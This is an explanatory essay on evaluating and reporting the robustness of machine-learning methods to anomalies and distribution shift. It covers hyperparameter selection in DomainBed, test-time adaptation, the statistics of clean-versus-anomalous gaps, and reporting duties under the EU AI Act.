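Ekstrand and colleagues trained and tested WECA, their method for forecasting cash withdrawals, on anomalies generated by the same formula, which they fitted to a single historical event. Every anomaly starts near the end of the input and continues into the forecast period. The ordinary baseline was trained only on normal series, so its higher error on anomalous series reflects the lack of anomalous training data as well as the absence of WECA. The models that used fine-tuning and plain contrastive learning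 were also trained on anomalous series, so comparing WECA with them gives better evidence of the method's own effect.

The results support the claim that the forecaster is robust to a known anomaly, a surge in withdrawals that resembles the historical one, but they are weak evidence about unforeseen anomalies. With the published parameters, the formula almost always raises demand, so the test contains almost no sudden collapses. Ekstrand and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested gradual drift, sensor failures or simultaneous changes in several variables. Their conclusion that the forecaster "can be deployed with confidence" for abrupt shifts in demand is therefore too strong.

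Training on expected anomalies is sensible in practice. For example, a bank that expects payment outages should train its forecaster on simulated outages. For a fair comparison, the ordinary model should then be trained on the same simulated outages.

Researchers can test how a method handles unforeseen anomalies by holding out whole anomaly types. If the types are surges, outages, drifts and stuck sensors, they would train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until they had held out each type once. Suppose an ordinary model has an error of 40 on outages, while a robust method has an error of 31 if its training included outages and 38 if it included only the other types. Then only 2 of the 9 points of improvement remain when outages are left out of training.

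New random draws from the same formula don't count as a held-out type of anomaly, and a held-out type must also differ enough from those available before the test. For example, speckle noise, one of the corruptions meant for tuning models before the ImageNet-C test, resembles the three kinds of noise in the test.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

A domain is a set of cases from one source or in one style, such as photographs, cartoons or sketches. Domain generalisation methods learn from several domains and then face a test on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, software for comparing these methods under equal conditions. The main difficulty is choosing the settings without data from the test domain. DomainBed offers three ways:

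1. Set aside part of each training domain and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on those parts combined. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
2. Leave out one training domain at a time, train on the rest and score the model on the domain left out. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains roughly as they differ from one another.
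3. Choose the settings on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, because it uses data that should be unknown.

They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. If a method has a penalty with adjustable strength, each strength gives a different model with a different score. Without a rule, a user doesn't know which model to train, and a reader can't rule out that the researchers used the test data to choose the published one.

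DomainBed compared ordinary training on the pooled domains with eight specialised methods, on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings per method for each test domain and ran the study three times, training 45,900 networks. When they chose settings on the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialised method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules for choosing settings.

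Their ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger alterations of the training images and careful tuning. A weak baseline can therefore make specialised methods look much better than they are, though those methods may still be useful, since they might also have gained from the same improvements.

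On one dataset, Colored MNIST, the rule for choosing settings determined which method was most accurate. The dataset contains coloured handwritten digits, and the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training and of two methods, IRM and MMD, which encourage a model to learn a representation that works across all domains.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary | IRM | MMD |
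|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | **52.0** | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Training domain left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | **42.6** |
| Test domain | 58.5 | **70.2** | 63.4 |

IRM looks almost 12 points better than ordinary training when settings are chosen with access to the test domain, but this lead disappears when they are chosen on the training domains.

The number of tuning trials also affects the comparison. Suppose a method's accuracy is normally distributed across random hyperparameter settings, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 settings is expected to be about 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of five about 1.2. Two identical methods could therefore differ by 0.7 points only because one had more trials. Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't make the search perfectly equal, since 20 trials cover two hyperparameters much more thoroughly than they cover six.

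Altering the training images can also give a method knowledge of the test. For Rotated MNIST, in which the domains are digits turned by different angles, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out rotating the training images because that would reproduce the shift being tested. For natural images, they allowed standard alterations, such as cropping and changing colours, which developers would use anyway.

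### Clean or anomalous validation data

The same question arises when developers choose between clean and anomalous validation data. Suppose two robust methods each have a weak and a strong setting, with the following accuracies in both validation and testing:

| Method and setting | Clean | Anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 92% | 70% |
| A, strong | 88% | 82% |
| B, weak | 91% | 75% |
| B, strong | 89% | 79% |

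Tuning on clean validation data selects the weak setting for both methods, and B then scores 75% on anomalous cases to A's 70%. Tuning on anomalous validation data selects the strong setting for both, and A scores 82% to B's 79%. The order on clean cases also reverses. If A's developers tune on anomalous data and B's on clean data, A leads by 7 points on anomalous cases, but 4 of those points come from B's use of the weak setting.

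With a mixed validation set, the choice of setting again depends on the anomaly rate. If the developers choose by pooled accuracy, they pick the strong setting for A when more than 25% of the validation cases are anomalous, but for B only when more than 33% are. At 30%, they therefore pick the strong setting for A and the weak one for B on the same validation set.

If users will have examples of the anomaly, as a hospital might have scans from its new machine, all methods can use anomalous validation data. To support a claim about unforeseen anomalies, the validation data should be clean or contain only types of anomaly that are not in the test data.

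Test data can influence settings even when researchers follow such a rule, for instance if they search only values that already worked well on the test domain. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, propose testing each trained model on several domains, because settings that suit one may not suit another. On part of NICO++, a collection of photographs taken in different surroundings, choosing settings separately for each of three test domains raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.5%. Choosing them for all three together reduced this unfair gain by 42%. In four comparisons of this kind, the reduction ranged from 35% to 79%.

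### Specialised methods in MMDG-Bench

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, applied similar controls to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, gives ordinary training and eight specialised methods the same data and tuning budget, which is the default settings plus ten random alternatives for each dataset. They chose the settings on the training domains and trained 7,402 networks in all.

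The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains. The figures for the two action-recognition tasks are for video and sound.

| Task | Ordinary | Best specialised | Worst specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 (MBCD) | 59.4 (RNA-Net) |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 (MOOSA) | 67.9 (NEL) |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) | 69.1 (MBCD) |
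| Sentiment of speakers | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) | 60.0 (NEL) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal improvements. That fits two of the four tasks, but the best method gained 5 points on kitchen actions and 8 on motor faults. The comparison also somewhat favours the specialised methods, since the best of eight test scores tends to be high partly by chance. Their finding that no method is best on every task has better support, since MBCD was the best method on kitchen actions but the worst on motor faults, where it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

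They also tested the models on corrupted inputs. Blurring the videos of humans, animals and cartoons lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points, depending on the method. Under corruption, SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh, while MOOSA stayed first. A method that copes with a new domain may therefore still be sensitive to corrupted inputs.

### What pretraining already covers

Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the web. Without any training on their videos, its largest version recognised 91.1% of the actions by humans, animals and cartoons, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method and 92.8% for a model trained on the test domains. In the kitchen videos, CLIP recognised only 33.0% of the actions.

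CLIP's web training images probably included many animals and cartoons, so these were more familiar to CLIP than to a model trained only on humans. CLIP is still the better choice for recognising actions in cartoons, but its lead doesn't show that its training method handles unfamiliar domains better.

Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They compared retraining the whole network with retraining only its last layer, which relies more on what the network had already learned. On Office-Home, retraining only the last layer gave higher average accuracy, 67.9% against 65.5%. On another dataset, when the test domain was sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, retraining only the last layer did far worse, 45.9% against 77.1%. This suggests that pretraining supplied much of the apparent generalisation to photographs.

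They recommend starting from networks pretrained without labels, or from random weights. With one kind of label-free pretraining, retraining the whole network became the better choice on Office-Home, by 57.3% to 43.4%. Starting from label-free pretraining reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the network may still have learned from similar images. Both starting points also lower accuracy, so the scores are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how well a product will work.

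### Methods that adapt during the test

Test-time adaptation changes a model using the test inputs but not their correct answers. The simplest form, BN-Adapt, takes the averages and spreads that a network uses to rescale its internal signals and recalculates them from the current batch of images. TENT also adjusts some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. EATA adds a filter that excludes uncertain or redundant images from those adjustments.

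Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 points over the unadapted model, and the other two raised it by about 12. But each method lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly with slight corruptions such as a small change in brightness. The largest loss they mention is 1.1 points, but these conditions are close to clean data, which may make up most of a system's inputs.

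The test setup made adaptation somewhat easier. All 200 images in a batch had the same corruption, and every method restarted from the original model when the corruption or its severity changed. A system in use would not normally have a signal for when to restart. The researchers' version of EATA also used 4,000 of the clean test images to limit how far the model could change, which gave it information that the other methods lacked. The effect was probably small, since EATA's accuracy differed from BN-Adapt's by only 0.09 points on average.

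Batch size also affects the score. On six of the corruptions, TENT averaged 83.8% with batches of 32 images, 85.1% with 128 and 84.8% with 512. BN-Adapt kept improving as the batches grew.

The mix of classes can matter much more. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptation methods for CLIP, including the paper's own method, StatA, on 11 ordinary image datasets. In one test, each batch had 64 images from one to four classes. In another, the methods received a whole dataset at once.

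| Method | 1–4 classes per batch | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Dirichlet | 68.5 | 29.5 |
| TransCLIP | 38.9 | **70.3** |
| StatA | **70.4** | 69.9 |

TransCLIP gains 5 points when all classes are present and loses 26 when only a few are. Batch size explains only part of the difference. With batches of 1,000 images, TransCLIP's accuracy was still lower with 5 to 25 classes (56.5%) than with 50 to 100 (64.4%).

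The order of the images can also change which method scores higher. When Zanella and colleagues mixed the classes fairly well across a stream of batches, another method, TDA, scored 67.7% and StatA scored 67.0%. When the classes came one after another, StatA scored 69.1% and TDA scored 66.6%. Testing on thoroughly shuffled images may therefore lead to the wrong choice of method for a video camera, which often records the same kind of object for minutes at a time.

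For a fair comparison, adaptive methods also need equal access to altered copies of each image. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran one method, DMN, with and without these copies. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, DMN's accuracy was 30.6% with the copies and 21.9% without them. Unadapted CLIP scored 21.8%, so nearly all of DMN's improvement on that dataset depended on the copies.

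### Measuring clean performance again

A model that adapts to corrupted images may become less accurate on clean ones. Researchers miss this loss if they measure the model's clean score only before adaptation. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) therefore tests models on clean data again after they have adapted to a stream of corrupted images. The table gives the error rates of a ResNet-50 adapted with TENT at three learning rates, with and without SCALAR. The paper adds SCALAR to discourage the model from predicting only a few classes.

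| Learning rate | TENT: corrupted | TENT: clean afterwards | With SCALAR: corrupted | With SCALAR: clean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for TENT | 67.5% | 32.9% | 66.5% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 88.3% | 97.1% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| High | 95.9% | 99.6% | 69.8% | 43.3% |

At the medium rate, TENT made the model almost useless even on clean images. That rate is 320 times the best one, so a careful developer would probably avoid it. The danger with SCALAR is less obvious, because going from the best rate to the medium one raised the error on corrupted images by only 0.9 points but the later error on clean images by 6.2 points.

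Even at the best rate, adaptation may have raised the clean error considerably. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had a clean error of 23.9%, 9 points lower than TENT's after adaptation. The starting models may have differed, so the proper baseline is the clean error of the same model before it adapts. A third measurement, on a stream of clean images with adaptation switched on, would show whether the method does harm when there is nothing to adapt to.

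An average can also hide that adaptation failed completely in some runs. In another experiment by Amar and Lindenbaum, two of three runs without SCALAR collapsed. The clean error afterwards averaged 76.4% with a standard deviation of 40.6 points, which fits two runs near 100% and one near 29%, none of them close to the average.

Anomalous inputs can lower a method's clean score during the same test, which makes that score depend on the anomaly rate. Sheng and colleagues mixed images altered by an attack into the stream and measured accuracy on the unaltered ones. Five of eight methods lost more than a point on average over ten datasets. On satellite images, the accuracy of DMN without the extra copies fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, below unadapted CLIP's 23.1%.

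### Attacks suited to the defence

When the anomalies are deliberate attacks, what the attacker knows about the defence matters as well as what information the method has about the attacks. The score on anomalous data will probably be too high unless the test attacks are designed to get past the defence.

Sheng and colleagues created their attacks against plain CLIP because many adaptation methods contain steps that prevent the usual attack algorithms from calculating how to change an image. Under these attacks, average accuracy on ten datasets was 1.8% for plain CLIP and 37.7% for ZERO, which takes a vote over altered copies of each image. This shows that ZERO resists attacks transferred from CLIP, but an attacker who took the vote into account might lower its accuracy much further.

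In general, accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest attack of the same kind. Researchers can lower that limit by trying several attacks and counting a case as correct only if the model withstands all of them. If a model has 60% accuracy under each of two attacks but gets only 40% of the cases right under both, an attacker who can choose the attack for each case would reduce its accuracy to 40%.

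Standard attacks, like those RobustBench uses, make scores easier to compare, but an unusual defence may need an attack designed for it. One useful check is to increase the permitted size of the changes until the attacker could replace the whole image. If accuracy stays high even then, the attack is probably failing for technical reasons, and the original score is weak evidence that the defence works.

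## What a fair report contains

Clean scores, anomalous scores and gaps are estimates from a limited number of test cases, so a fair report states how much they might vary from sample to sample. It also describes the baseline, the anomalies and the tuning, because an 8-point gap can mean very different things depending on these.

### The uncertainty of a gap

When each anomalous case is a copy of a clean one, the standard error of the gap depends on how many results flip. If $b$ of $n$ pairs go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the gap $d = (b-c)/n$ has the standard error

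$$\text{SE}(d) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - d^2\right)}.$$

Each pair contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the gap, and the expression in brackets is the variance of these contributions.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 clean cases right. On the anomalous copies it loses 120 of these and gains 40 others, which leaves 820. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 - 0.0064}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

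or 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from 5.6 to 10.4 points. If the 90% and 82% had come from two unrelated sets of 1,000 cases, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000}} \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 points. Unrelated sets would need about 1,550 cases each to match the precision of the 1,000 pairs.

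Researchers can use the same formula to plan a test. If 16% of results flip, a standard error of 2 points requires about 380 pairs, and a standard error of 1 point requires about 1,540. With 25 pairs, the standard error would be 7.8 points, almost as large as the gap.

For a numerical error such as the MAE, researchers subtract each case's clean error from its anomalous error. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Ratios such as the retention have no equally simple formula, but researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw $n$ pairs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratio. They do this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

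These calculations treat the pairs as independent, which fails when several altered copies come from one clean case. With $m$ copies of each of $n$ cases, and a correlation $r$ between the drops on copies of the same case, the results are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent pairs. For 25 tasks with 12 altered versions each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 46 pairs instead of 300. The simplest remedy is to average the drops over the copies of each case first and calculate the standard error from the 25 averages. Forecasts have the same problem if their time windows overlap or if one crisis affects many series at once.

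### Whether two gaps differ

A second model loses 80 of the same cases and gains 30, a gap of 5 points with an interval of 3.0 to 7.0. This overlaps the interval of 5.6 to 10.4 for the model with the 8-point gap, so a reader might conclude that the two models could be equally sensitive to the anomaly.

A better test subtracts the second model's drop from the first model's drop on each case. Both models tend to fail on the same difficult copies, and those cases cancel. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the difference is 1 in 70, −1 in 40 and 0 in the rest. The gaps then differ by 3 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the interval runs from about 1 to 5 points and excludes zero. Treating the two gaps as independent would give a standard error of 1.6 and an interval that includes zero.

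Another common mistake is to test each model's gap separately instead of testing the difference between the gaps. If one model has a gap of 5 points and another has a gap of 3, each with a standard error of 2, only the first is clearly above zero. But the gaps differ by just 2 points, and the standard error of that difference could easily be larger than 2.

A significantly smaller gap doesn't show that a method is better, since the gap may have shrunk because the clean score fell. The differences between methods in clean score and in anomalous score need the same case-by-case test.

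### Test cases and training runs

Retraining a network from different random starting weights produces a somewhat different model, so scores vary by chance with the starting weights as well as with the choice of test cases. Suppose researchers train a network five times and test all five versions on the same 200 photographs. The scores might all lie within half a point of 82%, but a different set of 200 photographs could easily have changed them all by 3 points, since the standard error from the choice of photographs is 2.7 points. The sample size for that standard error is still 200, not 1,000, because all five versions were tested on the same photographs.

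Someone choosing between two finished models mainly needs to know how much the scores could vary with the choice of test cases. To support a claim that a training method helps, a report also needs results from several training runs, because one lucky run could account for the improvement.

WECA's lead over plain contrastive learning is well within the spread between runs. Ekstrand and colleagues trained each method five times. On anomalous series, WECA's average error was 1.31 points lower, with standard deviations of 1.93 points for WECA and 0.96 for the other method. The standard error of the difference is

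$$\sqrt{\frac{1.93^2}{5} + \frac{0.96^2}{5}} \approx 0.96.$$

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard errors to each side, from −1.1 to 3.7 points. WECA could be several points better or slightly worse. If the true difference is 1.31 points, a study would need more than 20 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Elsewhere, the paper reports an error of 31.82 instead of 33.09 for what appears to be the same baseline, which would reduce WECA's lead to 0.04 points. Other results are much firmer. Fine-tuning's error on normal series is 2.80 points higher than WECA's, with a standard error of about 0.6. WECA's lead of 6.13 points over ordinary training is also large compared with the spread between runs, although the paper gives no standard deviation for ordinary training.

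Readers also need to know what a "±" means. The 1.93 for WECA is the standard deviation of single runs, while the standard error of their average is 0.86. A paper that prints the standard error without a label will look more than twice as precise as one that prints the standard deviation.

AgentPerturb's main limit is its small number of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash on clean Toolathlon tasks amounts to one task out of 25, and a score of 32% on 25 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. Xu and colleagues give no error bars in their main results. They also report a Toolathlon score of 34.0 for GPT-5.6-Sol, which would be eight and a half tasks out of 25. That score must come from some other calculation, which a fair report would explain.

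For language models, the wording of a question adds a third source of variation. Romanou and colleagues separate it from the difficulty of the questions. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance between questions, after averaging over their versions, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average variance between versions of the same question. Suppose one model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, however they are worded, and another answers every question correctly in eight of its ten versions. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but all the variance is between questions for the first model and between versions for the second. For some of the models that Romanou and colleagues tested, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. Each model answered each version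 only once, so this share also includes some random variation in its answers.

### What published studies report

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers test probes, which are small models that use a language model's internal signals to predict whether its answer is correct. It reports that 54% of papers tested only one type of shift, 61% left out a strong trained baseline and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. These percentages appear to cover only the 13 papers that tested any shift. The 54% figure may be wrong, because the review's own list seems to show six papers with a single type of shift, or 46%.

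No two papers used the same combination of shifted datasets, so readers can't compare their results directly. Seven papers reported a method that beat every baseline under shift, but none of them included both kinds of strong baseline.

Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to show how much these choices matter. They scored each probe by how well it ranked answers from least to most reliable, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table gives average scores for probes of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of short-answer questions, with a column for each choice of training data.

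| Method | Same dataset as test | Many other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of a middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe of the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention probe, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Hybrid (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
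| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Results from the second column alone would suggest that the hybrid method is robust, since its score doesn't fall there, but in the third column it is worse than chance. Without the last row, the middle-layer probe would also look fairly robust, because it stays well above chance throughout. But in all four shifted settings, a user would do better with the probability that the language model assigns to its own answer than with the probe.

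This simple baseline scored only −0.01 on questions with long answers, so beating it there proves little. A report also has to name the scoring method, because the results for long answers depended on how the researchers judged correctness. On medical questions, even without any shift, a probe trained on a language-model judge's verdicts scored 0.69 by that judge's verdicts and −0.08 by an automatic measure of factual consistency.

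Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both small and large shifts, reusing the shifted test sets of earlier papers, and publishing more negative results. They acknowledge that their own settings mix several kinds of change, because a new task usually also changes the subject and the level of difficulty.

*Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to full reporting. It studies methods that sort a pool of unlabelled images into classes, some known from labelled examples and some new. Wang corrupted a quarter of each pool at the highest severity and scored the clean images, the corrupted images and the whole pool separately. The table shows results on photographs of aircraft for the new method, Robust-GCD, and for SimGCD, the existing method it builds on.

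| Images | SimGCD | Robust-GCD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, known classes | 59.7% | 60.7% | +1.0 |
| Clean, new classes | 47.6% | 42.6% | −5.0 |
| Corrupted, known classes | 1.0% | 50.4% | +49.4 |
| Corrupted, new classes | 7.5% | 33.9% | +26.4 |
| Whole pool | 40.1% | 46.4% | +6.3 |

Whole-pool accuracy improved, but the separate scores show a 5-point loss on clean images of new classes. A report that gave only whole-pool accuracy would leave out this loss, which matters to anyone whose pool is mostly clean. Every result comes from a single run, but the loss recurred with frost, snow and three kinds of noise, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

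The difference between the methods also depends on the corruption. With shot noise, Robust-GCD was 6.6 points worse than the other method on clean images of known classes and 10.8 points worse on those of new classes, but 42.8 and 20.5 points better on corrupted images. Both methods had a whole-pool accuracy of 41.2%, so that score alone would suggest no effect. With fog, Robust-GCD was better on clean images too.

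Wang also varied the share of corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise, Robust-GCD's lead in whole-pool accuracy grew from 2.4 points when 5% of the pool was corrupted to 31.6 points when all of it was. For most of the other corruption rates, Wang doesn't report accuracy separately for clean and corrupted images, so readers can't tell how the loss of accuracy on clean aircraft photographs changes as corruption becomes rarer. On entirely clean pools, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on every dataset.

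The clean pools are also valuable because both methods learn from the pool, so corrupted images can damage SimGCD's results even on clean images. The published figures imply that on CIFAR-100, SimGCD correctly sorted about 83% of the new-class images in a clean pool, but only 48.5% of the clean new-class images when a quarter of the pool was corrupted. Robust-GCD scored 67.6% on those clean images, about 19 points above SimGCD under the same contamination but about 15 points below SimGCD's score in a clean pool.

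In the main tests, the method also had a good deal of information about the anomalies, because it chose from a library of 18 corruptions that included the ones in the pool. Wang tested how much this helped by leaving glass blur out of the library. On CIFAR-100, Robust-GCD then led SimGCD by only about 2 points, compared with an average of 19.8 for corruptions in the library. On photographs of birds, it still led by 8.8 points after fitting its own imitation of the blur.

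Results by type can also give a different impression from the average. Romanou and colleagues group their altered questions by what was altered and report the largest drop within each group. Averaged over the groups, the drop was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5. But when they padded the prompts with special characters, GPT-5 dropped by only 0.8 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.9. Because each figure is the largest drop in its group, groups with more alterations will tend to have higher figures even if their individual alterations are no more harmful.

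### A model results table

The following table shows how a report could present its main results, using invented numbers for a road sign classifier. The last column gives the robust method's score minus that of ordinary training, with a 95% interval in brackets.

| Test data | Ordinary training | Robust method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.5% | −1.5 (−2.3 to −0.7) |
| Light fog | 84.0% | 86.0% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.2) |
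| Heavy fog | 70.0% | 80.0% | +10.0 (8.0 to 12.0) |
| Light noise | 86.0% | 86.0% | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.1) |
| Heavy noise | 64.0% | 77.0% | +13.0 (10.7 to 15.3) |
| Light blur, not in training | 85.0% | 84.0% | −1.0 (−2.2 to 0.2) |
| Heavy blur, not in training | 67.0% | 67.0% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |
| Average of the six anomalies | 76.0% | 80.0% | +4.0 (2.8 to 5.2) |
| Gap | 14.0 points | 8.5 points | −5.5 (−6.8 to −4.2) |

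A note below the table would supply the details that readers need to interpret it:

> Each of the 1,000 test photographs has six altered copies, which count equally in the average. Both methods used the same network and the same training photographs, some with fog or noise but none with blur. We tried 20 settings per method and chose among them using clean validation photographs. Scores are averages over five training runs, and the intervals account for variation in both the choice of photographs and the training runs. Before scoring any model, we removed 12 photographs with unreadable signs.

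The table supports a claim like this: "Compared with ordinary training on the same photographs, the method raised accuracy by 10 points in heavy fog and 13 points under heavy noise, but lowered it by 1.5 points on clean photographs. We found no improvement on blur, which was not included in training."

The results don't support the claim that "the method makes the classifier robust to image corruption", because the improvement didn't extend to blur. They also don't show that the method is better overall. If 5% of the photographs classified in practice were anomalous, in the same mix as in the test, pooled accuracy would be 89.3% with ordinary training and 88.1% with the robust method. The robust method would be ahead only if more than 27% were anomalous.

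A claim that something didn't change needs an interval too. For heavy blur, the table shows that any effect is probably smaller than 2 points in either direction, which is more informative than "no significant difference". Ekstrand and colleagues describe WECA's accuracy on normal series as virtually unchanged, because its error differed from that of ordinary training by 0.03 points. Given the spread over five runs, WECA's average error is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, so the results are consistent with no change but also with a change of a point.

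A fair report also takes care not to overstate a trend. Xu and colleagues write that more capable agents tend to be more robust, though the trend is weak. With only ten models, the trend was not statistically significant on either benchmark, so "we found no clear relationship" would be safer wording.

Detailed tables also create more opportunities for chance findings. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on all 75 versions of ImageNet-C, about four of the 95% intervals for the difference in their scores would be expected to exclude zero. Researchers can avoid building a claim on one of these by naming the main comparison before the test and presenting the other results as exploratory.

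### A short checklist

A report on a robust method should give:

- the clean and anomalous scores separately, with the number of independent cases and how the researchers checked the targets;
- the gap, next to the two scores from which it comes;
- the same figures for the undefended counterpart, and for a simple baseline if one exists;
- results for each type and severity of anomaly, with the weights behind any average;
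- the anomaly rate behind any pooled figure;
- the data and number of trials used for tuning, and any anomalies the method had already met in training;
- the uncertainty of the main differences, and whether it covers test cases, training runs or both;
- every excluded case, run or condition, with the reason and whether the researchers decided on it before seeing the scores.

A report can briefly describe how the targets were checked. For example, Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 altered questions for each combination of test and alteration, and had three experts label samples of the riskiest kinds. They report that 99.8% of the judged questions kept all the information needed for the answer.

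If space is short, a data file can hold most of the rest. It should have one row per test case, with the case's identifier, anomaly type, severity and result for every method and run. Readers can then calculate the flips, the standard errors and the pooled score at their own anomaly rate.

### Guidance and legal duties

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against deliberate attacks, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised researchers to report accuracy both with and without an attack, so that readers can see how much a defence lowers accuracy on clean data. They also asked researchers to state what the attacker knows and can change, and to design attacks specifically for the defence being tested.

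In the same year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document published with a model that describes its intended use, training and test data, and performance. They recommended reporting separate results for relevant groups and conditions, such as lighting or camera type, along with the uncertainty of those results. A robustness table would fit naturally into such a card, but readers would learn only about the conditions the developers chose to include.

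The European Union's AI Act will make some of this reporting a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in recruitment or built into regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The instructions must also include information on robustness, according to the Commission's *Article 13* page.

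Article 15 doesn't set a minimum score or require separate clean and anomalous results. It leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. A provider could therefore try to meet the duty with one accuracy figure and a general description of robustness. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page urges providers to communicate performance clearly and without misleading statements, and a pooled accuracy that hides a failure in fog might well mislead a buyer. But recitals explain the law and don't create duties of their own, so this argument against relying on one figure has limited force.

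These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

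Providers who follow the EU's harmonised standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared, and the others were still in development. For now, developers have to decide for themselves which anomalies to test and how to report the results.
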